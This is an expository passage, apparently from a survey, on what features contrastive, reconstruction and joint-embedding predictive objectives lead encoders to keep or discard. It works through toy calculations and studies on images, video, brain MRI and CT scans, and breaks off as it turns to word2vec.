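
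In the third experiment, Chen, Luo and Li attached a random number to each image as a few extra binary channels, which the augmentations left unchanged. A few bits were enough to ruin the representation of MNIST digits, and the same happened with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size didn't prevent it.

### Why one shared feature can be enough

Suppose every photograph carries a random watermark of $b$ bits, and the network must pick a view's partner from 1,024 candidates. Guessing gives a loss of $\log 1024 \approx 6.9$. A network that reads only the watermark can rule out every candidate with a different one. With 5 bits about 32 wrong candidates remain, and the loss is about 3.5. With 10 bits roughly one remains, and the loss is about 0.6. With 15 bits the loss is about 0.02, so everything the network could still learn about dogs and beaches would lower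 it by at most 0.02. (These figures ignore the limit that the temperature puts on the loss.)

Each extra bit halves the number of wrong candidates left, so the batch would have to double to restore the pressure to learn something else. Chen, Luo and Li also attribute the effect to saturation of the term that spreads representations out, and they find that the required batch size grows exponentially with the number of bits.

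For the spectral contrastive loss, the augmentation graph can be used to calculate exactly how many encoder dimensions a watermark can fill. Both views in a positive pair always carry the same watermark, so every pattern that depends only on the watermark has eigenvalue 1, while the dog-or-cat pattern of the four pictures has eigenvalue 0.9. A watermark of $b$ bits has $2^b$ independent patterns of this kind, so a 7-bit watermark fills all the dimensions of a 128-dimensional encoder and leaves no room for the animal. If augmentation instead redrew the watermark at random for each view, all of these patterns except the constant one would have eigenvalue 0, and the dog-or-cat pattern would rank second, after the constant one.

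Colour distortion helps SimCLR in the same way, although a person has to choose which feature to spoil.

In preliminary experiments, the random bits also harmed BYOL, which has no wrong candidates to rule out, so ruling out candidates can't be the whole explanation. A general preference for features that augmentation doesn't change would explain the effect in both contrastive learning and BYOL. However, Chen, Luo and Li studied mostly contrastive methods and acknowledge that their datasets are not fully realistic.

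### Several encoders with the same loss

A stronger claim is that a contrastive loss may not favour any feature at all. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) define an encoder as suppressing a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. They prove that InfoNCE, with infinitely many wrong candidates, can reach its minimum both with an encoder that suppresses a given feature and with one that distinguishes all the feature's values.

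For example, suppose each picture's colour and shape are independent angles, each uniformly distributed around a circle, and augmentation changes neither. One encoder outputs the colour angle, and another outputs the shape angle. Both give partners identical vectors and spread the pictures evenly around the circle, so both achieve perfect alignment and perfect uniformity, and their losses are equal. The losses would still be equal with more wrong candidates, because the angles are continuous and no two pictures share exactly the same colour or shape.

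The proof assumes that views of different pictures never coincide. Saunshi and colleagues raised this case as an objection to the augmentation graph. In this case, the architecture and training procedure tend to favour features that are easy to compute.

Robinson and colleagues tested this on generated images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings. Encoders with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. On photographs with digits pasted over them, encoders with a lower loss tended to recognise the digits better and the objects worse. The encoders differed in more than their loss, so these correlations do not show that lowering the loss makes an encoder worse at recognising some features. They still count against a simple reading of Wang and Isola's results, in which better alignment and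 uniformity mean a better representation.

The temperature also changed which features the encoders learned. At a high temperature they represented colour well but shape and texture poorly, and at a low temperature the pattern reversed. Colour was already easy to read from an untrained network, which makes it a natural shortcut. A low temperature puts more weight on the wrong candidates that look most like the right one, and colour fails to distinguish these from it. Deliberately choosing harder wrong candidates had the same effect as lowering the temperature.

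In both cases, learning the new features made the network represent the old ones less well. Robinson and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where the right and wrong candidates all share some feature, every encoder that minimises the limiting loss suppresses that feature. For example, if every picture in a comparison shows a beach, encoding the beach cannot help the network find the matching picture, and it takes up room in the representation that could be used to tell the pictures apart.

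Their remedy, implicit feature modification, alters the representations instead of the pictures. For each view, it shifts the vectors of the partner and the wrong candidates by up to a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss most. Because the view's own vector has length 1, the worst shift lowers its similarity to the partner by $\varepsilon$ and raises its similarity to every wrong candidate by the same amount. A feature that separates the pictures only narrowly is no longer enough, so the encoder has to find others. Training uses the average of the ordinary and altered losses. Robinson and colleagues report that this reduces suppression and improves results on vision and medical-imaging tasks.

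### Why pixel error favours high variance

Chen, Luo and Li also tested their random bits on a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The bits did much less harm there than in contrastive training. Reconstruction error is a sum over pixels, so getting the bits right doesn't reduce the error on the rest of the image. In contrastive training, once the model has learned one feature that identifies the image well, learning others can barely reduce the loss.

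Reconstruction instead favours the features that account for the most variance in the pixels. A linear autoencoder keeps the principal components, and its error is the sum of the variances along the directions it drops. Suppose that in the four pictures, changing the beach to grass alters many pixels and gives a variance of 100 along one direction, while changing the dog to a cat gives a variance of 4 along another. An autoencoder that can keep only one number has an error of 4 if it keeps the background and 100 if it keeps the animal, so it keeps the background. How often the two views agree determined what the contrastive encoder kept, but it doesn't affect the autoencoder's error.

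Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured how much this matters for recognition. They took TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and removed either the low-variance or the high-variance directions from every image before training a classifier with labels. With the leading directions, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, the classifier reached 45% accuracy on new images. With the trailing directions, which hold only 20%, it reached 55%. (The two sets overlap.)

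This comparison is weaker evidence against reconstruction than the title suggests. Natural images concentrate their variance in a few directions, so the trailing set must contain far more directions than the leading one. To account for this, Balestriero and LeCun also calculated how much of the class structure a linear encoder captures if it keeps the $K$ leading directions. For images without backgrounds, a $K$ of about a fifth of the input's dimensions was enough to match the class structure closely. For TinyImageNet, the captured share rose only in proportion to $K$. This suggests that high-variance directions in TinyImageNet are about as useful for recognition as any others, so an autoencoder gains nothing for recognition by learning them first.

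The order in which autoencoders learn features makes this problem worse. In several kinds of deep autoencoder, the directions of highest variance appeared early in the reconstructions and those of lower variance much later. This may be why masked autoencoders keep improving at recognition long after their reconstructions look convincing.

Autoencoders with the same reconstruction error can also differ in how useful their features are for classification. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, identical except that one of each pair also received a classification signal. For the same reconstruction error, on both training and test images, accuracy could range from about 50% to almost 90%. So a large enough encoder can learn useful features without increasing the reconstruction loss, but the loss does not favour them.

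### What corruption changes

Masked autoencoders hide part of the input, and older denoising autoencoders add noise to it. A calculation in one direction shows when this helps. If the data have variance $\lambda$ along a direction and the corruption adds noise of variance $a$, the best linear guess multiplies the noisy value by $\lambda/(\lambda+a)$ and reduces the squared error by

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda+a}$$

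An encoder with limited room keeps the directions where this reduction is largest. If $a$ is the same in every direction, a larger $\lambda$ always gives a larger reduction, so the encoder keeps exactly the directions it would have kept without noise. Correspondingly, Balestriero and LeCun prove that for linear models, equal Gaussian noise in every direction never improves the representation for any later task.

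Masking can bring reconstruction closer to classification, because the encoder then needs features that help to predict a hidden patch from the visible ones. In linear calculations, it did so on CIFAR-100 but was mostly harmful on a simple digit dataset where the two tasks already agreed well. The best patch size also varied between datasets. Masking reportedly raised a masked autoencoder's ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74%, but it can't be tuned properly without knowing the task.

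### Shape, texture and attention

The two kinds of training also produce different internal behaviour in vision transformers. These models cut an image into patches, and attention weights determine how much information each patch receives from the others. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that contrastive training leads to attention between more distant patches, especially in the later layers, and captures global patterns such as an object's shape. Masked training relies more on fine detail and texture, and mainly affects the early layers.

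Contrastive attention also became nearly the same for every patch. That helps a linear classifier separate whole images, but it makes the representation less varied and hurts tasks that need an answer for each part of the image. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) analyses training on a model of image data and likewise finds that masked reconstruction learns diverse attention patterns, while contrastive learning collapses to global ones.

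The variance account alone doesn't explain why masked models favour texture. In natural images the directions of highest variance are mostly smooth changes in brightness, so an autoencoder should learn those before fine detail. This may not conflict with Park and colleagues' results, since they measured frequency in the representations, not in the pixels. Masking also changes which features reduce the reconstruction error. Contrastive training doesn't always favour shape, either. In Robinson and colleagues' convolutional SimCLR encoders, texture was always easier to decode than shape. The claim that contrastive models learn shape and masked models learn texture therefore applies to comparisons between vision transformers, and it depends heavily on the architecture.

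### When latent-space prediction beats reconstruction

In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put both biases into one linear model and solved it exactly. The data vary along $k$ useful directions, with variances $s_j$, and along other directions that contain only irrelevant noise, with variances $g_i$. The encoder has $k$ outputs and should keep the useful directions. Augmentation adds Gaussian noise of variance $\theta$ in every direction, plus a further variance of $\alpha^2 g_i$ along the irrelevant ones, where $\alpha$ measures how well the augmentation imitates the irrelevant variation.

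Let $\lambda$ be a direction's variance in the data and $a$ the total variance that augmentation adds there. The reconstruction encoder ranks directions by $\lambda^2/(\lambda+a)$, as above. The joint-embedding encoder must make its outputs uncorrelated and of variance 1, so the size of a direction stops mattering, and it ranks them by $\lambda/(\lambda+a)$, the fraction of the variance that both views share. With unlimited data, each encoder finds the useful directions only if all of them outrank all the irrelevant ones. Define

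$$\delta=\min_j \frac{s_j}{s_j+\theta_j},\qquad \eta=\min_j \frac{s_j}{\sqrt{s_j+\theta_j}}$$

The conditions, which must hold for every irrelevant direction $i$, are then

$$\text{joint embedding:}\quad \alpha^2 > \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}-\frac{\theta_i}{g_i}$$

$$\text{reconstruction:}\quad \alpha^2 > \frac{g_i}{\eta^2}-1-\frac{\theta_i}{g_i}$$

Only the reconstruction condition contains a term that grows with the size of the irrelevant variation. Joint embedding needs less help from the augmentation than reconstruction does if every $g_i$ is above $\eta^2/\delta$, and more if every $g_i$ is below it. When some are above and some below, the result does not determine which method needs less.

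In this example, the animal is the useful direction, with variance 4, and the background is the irrelevant one, with variance 100. The ordinary augmentation adds variance 1 along the animal direction and none along the background. Then $\delta = 0.8$, $\eta^2 = 3.2$ and the dividing line is 4, the variance of the animal direction. Joint embedding discards the background once augmentation adds a variance of more than 25 to it, while reconstruction requires more than 3,025. If the background's variance were only 1, reconstruction would ignore it without any added variance, but joint embedding would still need the augmentation to add some.

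More data cannot replace the right augmentation for either method, whereas with supervised learning in the same model, enough labelled examples remove the effect of the noise whatever the augmentation. A feature that no augmentation changes gets the highest possible joint-embedding score, 1, as the random bits did.

The model assumes that noise never falls on the useful directions and that the encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are useful directions. Which features are irrelevant also depends on the task. If the task is to sort photographs by background, the animal is the noise, and because its variance is small, the same theorem implies that reconstruction is the better choice.

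Van Assel and colleagues confirmed the predictions with linear models on noisy MNIST digits. For deep networks, they compared linear probes on 100 ImageNet classes under pixelation, Gaussian noise and zoom blur. From the mildest to the most severe setting, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% of its starting value for a masked autoencoder, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. The masked autoencoder's larger drop agrees with the theorem, but this is a loose test because blur and pixelation remove useful detail instead of adding separate irrelevant variation, and BYOL used a different architecture from the other two. A more specific check used VICReg on photographs with artificial fog. Adding mild fog to the augmentations made the classes easier to separate, as the theorem predicts.

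### A case where reconstruction wins

Natural photographs have large and variable backgrounds, which ought to favour joint embedding, but brain scans may not have such backgrounds. In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI*, Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues (2026) trained masked autoencoders (MAE) and JEPAs on 58,781 scans, cropped to the brain, then tested the models on seven diagnostic tasks. They also tried adding a penalty on errors in fine detail to MAE, and variance and covariance penalties like VICReg's to JEPA.

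The table gives the area under the ROC curve with the encoder frozen. For a two-way diagnosis, this area is the chance that the classifier ranks a random case above a random control, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. ADNI and NACC are collections of scans.

| Task | MAE | MAE, detail loss | JEPA | JEPA, variance and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, ADNI | 0.914 | 0.922 | 0.680 | 0.709 |
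| Alzheimer's disease, NACC | 0.725 | 0.742 | 0.672 | 0.719 |
| Mild cognitive impairment, ADNI | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.716 | 0.694 |
| Mild cognitive impairment, NACC | 0.702 | 0.676 | 0.612 | 0.569 |
| Tumour grade, two groups | 0.761 | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.673 |
| Tumour grade, several groups | 0.755 | 0.762 | 0.599 | 0.640 |
| Autism | 0.616 | 0.610 | 0.531 | 0.572 |

The plain masked autoencoder beat the plain JEPA on every task, and did so again when the researchers fine-tuned the encoders. Both extra losses helped with Alzheimer's disease and tumours but hurt with mild cognitive impairment, where the changes in the brain are subtler.

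Ergün and colleagues suggest that the detail loss helps when the disease appears as fine structure. The tumour scans did contain about 1.9 times as much high-frequency energy as the autism scans, though the two datasets also came from different scanners and patients. Most of the differences between the variants are small, and five of the seven tasks used a single train-test split. The gap between the families is larger, up to 0.23, but the two also differed in input size and learning rate, and neither had a version tuned for this kind of image. The results are good evidence against a general rule that predicting representations works better than predicting pixels, but weaker evidence about why predicting pixels worked better here.

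## What does a model that predicts its own representations choose to encode?

The masked autoencoders that Ergün and colleagues trained on brain scans have a fixed target, whereas a JEPA's target changes as its encoder learns. If the encoder ignores the dog in a photograph, the JEPA never has to predict the dog. A JEPA can therefore lower its loss by predicting better or by encoding things that are easier to predict, and the loss formula does not specify what those things are.

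The formula does not fix the coordinates either. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if an encoder $f(x)$ and a predictor $q(z)$ reach zero error, then so do $Af(x)$ and $A\,q(A^{-1}z)$ for any invertible matrix $A$. As with the spectral contrastive loss, this change of coordinates makes no difference to a linear probe. The formula also leaves open which features enter the representation, which matters more.

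The penalty against collapse limits that freedom. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue in *LeJEPA* that the usual safeguards are fragile and that a degenerate representation can satisfy some of them. Their alternative, SIGReg, pushes representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. It projects a batch of representations onto many random lines and penalises any departure from a bell curve along each. Every encoder that satisfies SIGReg has the same distribution of outputs, so only the prediction error can favour one set of features over another.

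### Slow features

In video, the hidden part of the input can be the next frame, and the easiest things to predict are those that stay the same. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, trace this line of work to slow feature analysis, a 2002 method for finding properties that change little between frames. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, argue that JEPAs favour such properties even when they are useless.

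Their argument starts with videos of a dot moving over random noise. The noise differs between videos but stays fixed within each one. Suppose the encoder copies some of the noise values and ignores the dot, and the predictor returns its input unchanged. The prediction error is then zero. The copied values also satisfy VICReg's variance and covariance penalties, because they vary between videos and are independent of one another. The loss is therefore at its minimum, although the representation contains no information about the dot. InfoNCE has the same problem, because this encoder can also achieve perfect alignment and uniformity.

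To see whether training reaches such a solution, Sobal and colleagues trained JEPAs on a million 17-frame videos of a moving dot. The predictor also received the dot's displacement since the previous frame as an action. The backgrounds were random noise or overlaid photographs, and either stayed fixed or changed at every frame. The researchers then trained a linear layer to recover the dot's position from the learned representations. JEPAs trained with VICReg or SimCLR losses did well when the background changed but failed when it was fixed, even with settings tuned separately for each noise level. A model that reconstructed pixels did well in both cases unless the noise was much brighter than the dot.

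The dot moves quickly, but the predictor can calculate its next position exactly by adding the displacement to its present one, so predictability alone does not explain why the background dominated the representation. One possible reason is that the dot has only two coordinates, while the background supplies hundreds of independent numbers that the encoder can copy to fill its representation. Levy and colleagues cite a similar finding by the Enigma Team (2026), in which even a small fixed pattern occupied most of a JEPA's representation. They also cite Karmann and colleagues (2026), whose JEPA for the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball.

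### Predictable directions in deep linear networks

Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, replaced slowness with a more general quantity. They analysed $L$-layer linear encoders in which each direction of the data evolves separately during training. Let $\lambda$ be the covariance between the input and the target along a direction, and let $\rho$ be $\lambda$ divided by the input's variance there. A direction with large variance but small $\rho$ is mostly noise, while one with large $\rho$ is influential, because its value in the input is a good predictor of its value in the target.

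*CaMBRAIN* (2026), which applies this analysis to a model of brain recordings, gives the encoder's final strength along a direction as

$$\bar w_{\text{JEPA}} = \rho^{L}, \qquad \bar w_{\text{MAE}} = \rho^{L/(L+1)}$$

With one layer, directions with $\rho = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.5$ end at 0.90 and 0.50 in the JEPA, and at 0.95 and 0.71 in the masked autoencoder. With five layers, the JEPA's values fall to 0.59 and 0.03, while the masked autoencoder's fall only to 0.92 and 0.56. The deeper JEPA therefore barely encodes the noisier direction, although no term in the loss penalises noise.

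The two models differ less in the order in which they learn directions. Between two directions with the same $\lambda$, the JEPA learns the one with the larger $\rho$ slightly earlier. The relative gap in timing is of the order of $\epsilon^{1/L}$ for the JEPA and $\epsilon^{(L-1)/L}$ for the masked autoencoder, where $\epsilon$ is the scale of the starting weights and $L$ is the number of layers. If $\epsilon$ is one millionth and there are five layers, these factors are about 0.06 and 0.00002. With two layers, the gaps are of the same order.

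The analysis explains how a JEPA can drop noise that a masked autoencoder keeps. It assumes that the encoder and predictor are linear, and that each direction carries information only about its own future. The second assumption fails in a video of a car braking for a pedestrian, because the pedestrian's position helps predict the car's motion.

### A cue that matters but cannot be predicted

Both accounts suggest that a JEPA will drop an unpredictable feature even if a task depends on it. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) tests this in a small environment. Each observation is a 12-by-12-pixel image with a striped background that moves in a fully predictable way. A patch in one corner is either on or off, and an agent earns a reward if its action matches the patch. The patch is easy to see and determines the best action, but it takes a new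 random value at every step, so earlier observations don't help predict it.

A linear probe on the JEPA's representation identified the state of the patch with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A probe on a model that reconstructed pixels reached 100%. The JEPA's representation still varied along roughly 40 effective dimensions, so it had not collapsed. Enlarging the representation from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised the probe's accuracy only to 56%. This is consistent with the problem lying in the objective, since encoding a random bit adds prediction error regardless of the representation's size.

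In a second environment, Pendharkar varied how predictable the patch was without changing its importance for the reward. The probe scored 100% when the patch kept its value from one step to the next and 61% when the value was random. Adding a training signal from the reward fixed the problem with few labels. The probe reached 77% with reward labels on 2% of the steps and 100% with labels on 5%.

The experiment separates predictability from usefulness, which most real data would not allow. It used tiny artificial images and three training runs per condition, and Pendharkar does not claim that large pretrained JEPAs lose important cues in practice. The patch was also unusual because it gave the predictor no information about the rest of the image.

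### Predictive closure

A traffic light does help to predict the rest of the scene, which is why the theory of Levy and colleagues, predictive closure, compares whole sets of features. Let $S$ be such a set, and let $Y_t(S)$ be their joint values in the observation $X_t$ at time $t$. The theory holds that an ideally trained encoder represents a set

$$S^\star \in \underset{S\ \text{feasible}}{\arg\max}\; I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

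The quantity on the right is called the set's predictive information. A set is feasible if its entropy equals $H(P)$, the entropy of the distribution $P$ that the regulariser imposes on the representation, so adding a feature usually means dropping another.

The proof begins with the squared prediction error. Suppose that, given the present representation $Z_t$, the next one is Gaussian around the best prediction, with the same variance $\sigma$ in each of its $k$ dimensions. The lowest possible loss is then $k\sigma$, and the mutual information between successive representations is

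$$I(Z_t;Z_{t+1}) = H(P) - \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma) - \text{constant}$$

The regulariser fixes $H(P)$, so a smaller error means more mutual information. Levy and colleagues show that the representation and the full set of features it encodes determine each other, so the information about the next representation equals the predictive information of the set. If the errors are not Gaussian, minimising the loss only raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

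Predictive information also splits into parts that are easier to reason about:

$$I(Y_t;Y_{t+1}) = H(P) - \underbrace{H(Y_{t+1}\mid X_t)}_{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}} - \underbrace{I(X_t;Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t)}_{\text{predictive leakage}}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the set's next values that remains after seeing the whole present observation. Predictive leakage is the information about those values that is in the present observation but missing from the encoded features. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (Huang, 2026) proposes a related diagnostic, which checks whether older history improves the prediction once the model has its present representation.

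Suppose a representation has room for two bits and a scene has four yes-or-no features. A traffic light is red or green at random at every step, and a cyclist's next move depends only on the light's present colour. The other two features, perhaps a shop sign and a street lamp, each keep their present value with probability 0.8, independently of everything else. Neither the light's colour nor the cyclist's move predicts its own next value, because the colour is random at each step and the move depends only on the previous colour. The table gives the three quantities in bits.

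| Features kept | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and cyclist | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Sign and lamp | 1.44 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Cyclist and sign | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Light and sign | 1.72 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Sign and lamp, if each persists with probability 0.9 | 0.94 | 0 | 1.06 |

Ranking features by how well they predict themselves would always put the sign and the lamp first. Predictive closure instead selects the light and the cyclist when the persistence is 0.8, because the light removes all the uncertainty about the cyclist, which makes up for the light's own randomness. The selection switches to the sign and the lamp at a persistence of about 0.89. At 0.9, they carry slightly more information than the light and the cyclist, neither of which has changed.

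The Gaussian assumption fails in this example because a random light makes the next representation jump to one of two places. If each feature is coded as −1 or +1 and the representation holds two uncorrelated numbers of variance 1, keeping the light and the cyclist gives a squared error of 1, all from the light. A feature that persists with probability $p$ has an error of $1-(2p-1)^2$, so keeping the sign and the lamp gives 1.28 at $p=0.8$ and 0.72 at $p=0.9$. In both cases, the set with the lower error is the one the table favors. At $p=0.87$, however, the sign and the lamp carry less information than the light and the cyclist (0.89 bits against 1) but have a lower error (0.90 against 1). The information rule can therefore give the wrong set when two sets are nearly tied.

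### Tests on image collages

Levy and colleagues tested the theory on collages of CIFAR-10 photographs, using a representation with only three dimensions. They trained each JEPA with SIGReg, froze the encoder and used small nonlinear classifiers to detect what information the representation had kept.

In the traffic-light experiment, each collage held two photographs and a small coloured patch. At each step, one photograph was replaced with a new one. With probability $q$ the patch's colour determined which one, and otherwise the choice was random. The next colour was always random, and each photograph had an even chance of being kept at every $q$. If the encoder fully represented both photographs, the colour would supply no information about their next values at $q=0$, 0.19 bits at $q=0.5$ and 1 bit at $q=1$. The patch did become easier to decode as $q$ rose.

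Another experiment tested whether one set of features can displace another. Four photographs formed two pairs, A with B and C with D, and each photograph could reappear in its partner's place in the next frame. The researchers raised the probability that C would reappear in D's place from 0.6 to 1 and left the other probabilities, including those for A and B, unchanged. In all three training runs, the representation shifted from A and B towards C and D.

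An encoder can represent a highly predictable set less well than a competing one if the set is too large. In a third experiment, the researchers kept A and B unchanged and expanded the competing group from 2 photographs to 16, without changing its average copying probability. The group's photographs became harder to decode at each expansion, and at 16 the encoder represented A and B better than the group. With a weaker regulariser, this reversal occurred in only one of three runs. Each photograph also covered fewer pixels in the larger groups, so some of the decline may have occurred because small images are harder to recognise.

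These experiments support the direction of each predicted effect but give little evidence of its size in a large model. Each condition had at most three training runs, and the JEPAs learned imperfectly. In the traffic-light experiment with $q=1$, the model's prediction was closer to the real next frame than to an impossible alternative 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Steering what a JEPA keeps

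If features enter the representation as a set, favouring one should also help the features that predict it or that it predicts. Levy and colleagues added a small loss for reconstructing a coarse version of photograph C. At the largest weight they tried, the classifiers detected D almost as well as C, although no loss rewarded reconstructing D, and they detected A and B less well. This could help when nobody can write a loss for the desired feature. For example, a loss on an object's velocity might strengthen the representation of its position. However, the experiment used only one training run per setting, and some of those runs already represented D well.

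Giving the predictor extra information can also steer the encoder, without an added loss. When the researchers supplied C directly to the predictor, the main encoder represented D better if C was copied to D's place at least 75% of the time, and worse at 60%. A also became easier to detect, and B usually became harder. Predictive closure doesn't explain this difference between A and B, because they are useful only as a pair.

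An agent's action also gives the predictor information, so Levy and colleagues suggest that a JEPA that receives actions should favour features that the agent affects. One of Pendharkar's results counts against this. In one version of the environment, the agent's action switched the corner patch and the predictor received the action, so the patch's next value was predictable. Yet a probe on the representation still scored 51%. Perhaps the predictor never learned to combine the patch with the action while it could reduce its loss more easily by predicting the moving background. If so, what the model encodes depends less on whether a feature is predictable in principle than on whether training finds the rule that predicts it.

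### Lesions in CT scans

*The Predictability Bias of Joint-Embedding Predictive Learning in Medical Imaging* (Drexel, Kainz and colleagues, 2026) looks for these effects in a large JEPA trained on real data. The liver is in much the same place in everyone, so the surrounding organs help to predict it, but a small liver tumour may leave no sign outside the region it occupies.

TAP-JEPA learned from 113,611 CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. It divides each scan into cubes 24 mm on a side. The encoder receives about 16% of the cubes within the body, and the predictor estimates a trailing teacher network's representations of the rest. The teacher receives the whole scan. The loss is the mean absolute error, so the best prediction for each coordinate of a representation is its median given the visible cubes. If 5% of otherwise identical scans had a lesion at some spot and the visible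 cubes contained no evidence of it, the best prediction would be the value for healthy tissue. Under squared error, the best prediction would move 5% of the way towards the value for the lesion.

Drexel and colleagues use the term "predictability bias" for this dependence on what the visible context can resolve. To measure it, they replayed the training procedure on annotated scans that the model had not seen. They used linear probes to identify either lesions or organs, first from the teacher's representation of a hidden cube and then from the predictor's estimate of it. The table reports average precision, rescaled so that 0 is random ranking and 1 is perfect ranking. They also used a baseline based only on facts such as the cube's position and its distance from the visible cubes. The last column shows what fraction of the teacher's advantage over this baseline was lost in the predictor's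 estimate.

| Property, scans | Teacher | Prediction | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions, abdomen | 0.434 | 0.298 | 36.7% |
| Organs, abdomen | 0.886 | 0.820 | 11.2% |
| Lesions, chest | 0.341 | 0.243 | 31.8% |
| Organs, chest | 0.956 | 0.925 | 6.2% |

The researchers also paired each lesion with a healthy region of the same shape in the same organ and measured how far apart the two were. In the predictions, this separation shrank for all six types of lesion they could test, from 18% for scarring to 72% for liver lesions. On average, lesions moved 34.7% of the way towards healthy tissue, while healthy tissue moved 13.6% of the way towards the lesions. For kidney lesions, however, the healthy regions moved more. For liver lesions, the separation shrank more when the nearest visible cube was farther away. For kidney lesions and scarring, the separation shrank less than it did along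 random directions, so general blurring could account for both.

This is good evidence that surroundings predict organs better than lesions, but weaker evidence that the encoder discards lesions. The predictor estimates the contents of a hidden cube and inevitably loses some of them, whereas doctors would use the encoder on complete scans. The teacher's representation of complete scans contains information about lesions. The teacher separated lesions less well than organs, but the small size and rarity of lesions could also explain this, and Drexel and colleagues did not train a matching model with another objective for comparison.

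In one test of the encoder's output for complete scans, the researchers trained classifiers to detect each of seven kinds of disease, then deleted every cube that overlapped the lesion. For four of the seven, this reduced the classifier's decision margin by at most 0.45%, which suggests that these classifiers relied mostly on something other than the lesion's own cubes. The representation may still have included the lesion, because the network could have passed information about it to neighbouring cubes before the deletion. For collapsed or fluid-filled lung tissue, deletion reduced the margin by 10.5%. Despite the bias, TAP-JEPA was competitive with the best CT encoders at classifying whole scans.

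### When an unpredictable signal survives

A proof published a month earlier seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance*, Mikulasch and Zenke (2026) prove that a predictive model can recover a partly random signal while separating it from irrelevant noise. They assume that a signal $s$ and a nuisance variable $n$ together produce each observation $x = g(s,n)$, that the context $c$, such as the preceding frames, helps to predict $s$, and that $n$ is independent of $c$ once $s$ is known.

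Suppose $s$ is a cyclist's position, which equals the predicted position plus a random wobble, and $n$ is camera noise that changes at every frame. The encoder cannot subtract the wobble, because the current frame shows only the actual position and computing the predicted one would require earlier frames. To preserve all the information the frame shares with the past, the encoder must encode the actual position, including the wobble. It can drop the camera noise, which contains no further information about the past.

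For Gaussian signals, the objective is the version of latent distribution matching that includes mutual information. If training reaches its global maximum, the representation $z$ keeps everything that the observation reveals about the context. Comparing any context $c$ with a reference context $c_0$ then gives

$$(\mu_\star(c)-\mu_\star(c_0))^{\top}\Sigma_\star^{-1}s = (\mu(c)-\mu(c_0))^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z + \text{constant}$$

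Here $\mu_\star$ and $\mu$ are the true and learned predictions, and $\Sigma_\star$ and $\Sigma$ are the covariances of the noise around them. If different contexts shift the true prediction in every direction, there are enough of these equations to solve for the signal, and $s = Az + b$ for some matrix $A$ and vector $b$. Mikulasch and Zenke's earlier theorem required an encoder that distinguished all observations. This one allows the encoder to discard the nuisance, but the encoder may still keep it if the representation has spare dimensions.

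In one paper's simulations with 15 nuisance variables, recovery of the signal depended heavily on how the loss estimated entropy. With a 20-dimensional signal, a linear readout explained 98% of the signal's variation when the loss used the covariance matrix, roughly as VICReg does. It explained only 44% when the loss placed bumps of probability around other points, an estimator the paper relates to SimCLR. Of the assumptions the paper relaxed, the requirement that the context predict the signal mattered most.

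The theorem and the CT study do not contradict each other, because they make different assumptions. The theorem assumes a representation large enough to hold the whole signal, a perfectly optimised objective that explicitly rewards entropy, and a signal that depends on the context in every direction. TAP-JEPA uses a trailing teacher instead of an entropy term, and the presence of a lesion is not a Gaussian variable. More importantly, a lesion that leaves no trace in the visible cubes counts as nuisance under the theorem's definition, like camera noise, so the theorem does not guarantee that the model will encode it. Sobal and colleagues' fixed background does count as signal, because successive frames share it.

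The theorem also treats the traffic light differently than predictive closure does, because it allows separate encoders for the context and the current observation. The context encoder can keep the light because the light predicts the cyclist, while the observation encoder drops it because nothing predicts the light. The JEPAs that Levy and colleagues trained use the same encoder for both, so whatever helps with the prediction also becomes part of the target. The theorem assumes room for the whole signal, while predictive closure describes what happens when there isn't enough.

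According to predictive closure, a model could still encode a lesion it cannot predict if the lesion helps it predict the surrounding tissue. Drexel and colleagues tested this by replacing the features of a visible lesion with average features from elsewhere in the same organ, doing the same for a matched healthy region, and measuring how much worse the model predicted nearby hidden tissue. Replacing the healthy region worsened predictions more for all six types of lesion, and the difference was statistically significant for four. The effect weakened or reversed when they replaced the features only partly or tested the tissue immediately around each region. At the distances they mainly tested, 24 to 96 mm, lesions do not seem to provide the predictive help that would make them worth encoding.

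## What does a language model learn by predicting the next token?

A language model's target is the next token in a text. Training cannot change that target, whereas a JEPA can lower its loss by leaving unpredictable things, such as a lesion, out of its own targets. A language model's loss is lowest when it gives every possible next token its true probability in that context. Many different representations could produce this ideal output.

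The implicit objective is easiest to identify in word2vec, a simpler language method that Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. Word2vec learns one vector for each word from the words that occur near it.

### Word vectors and pointwise mutual information

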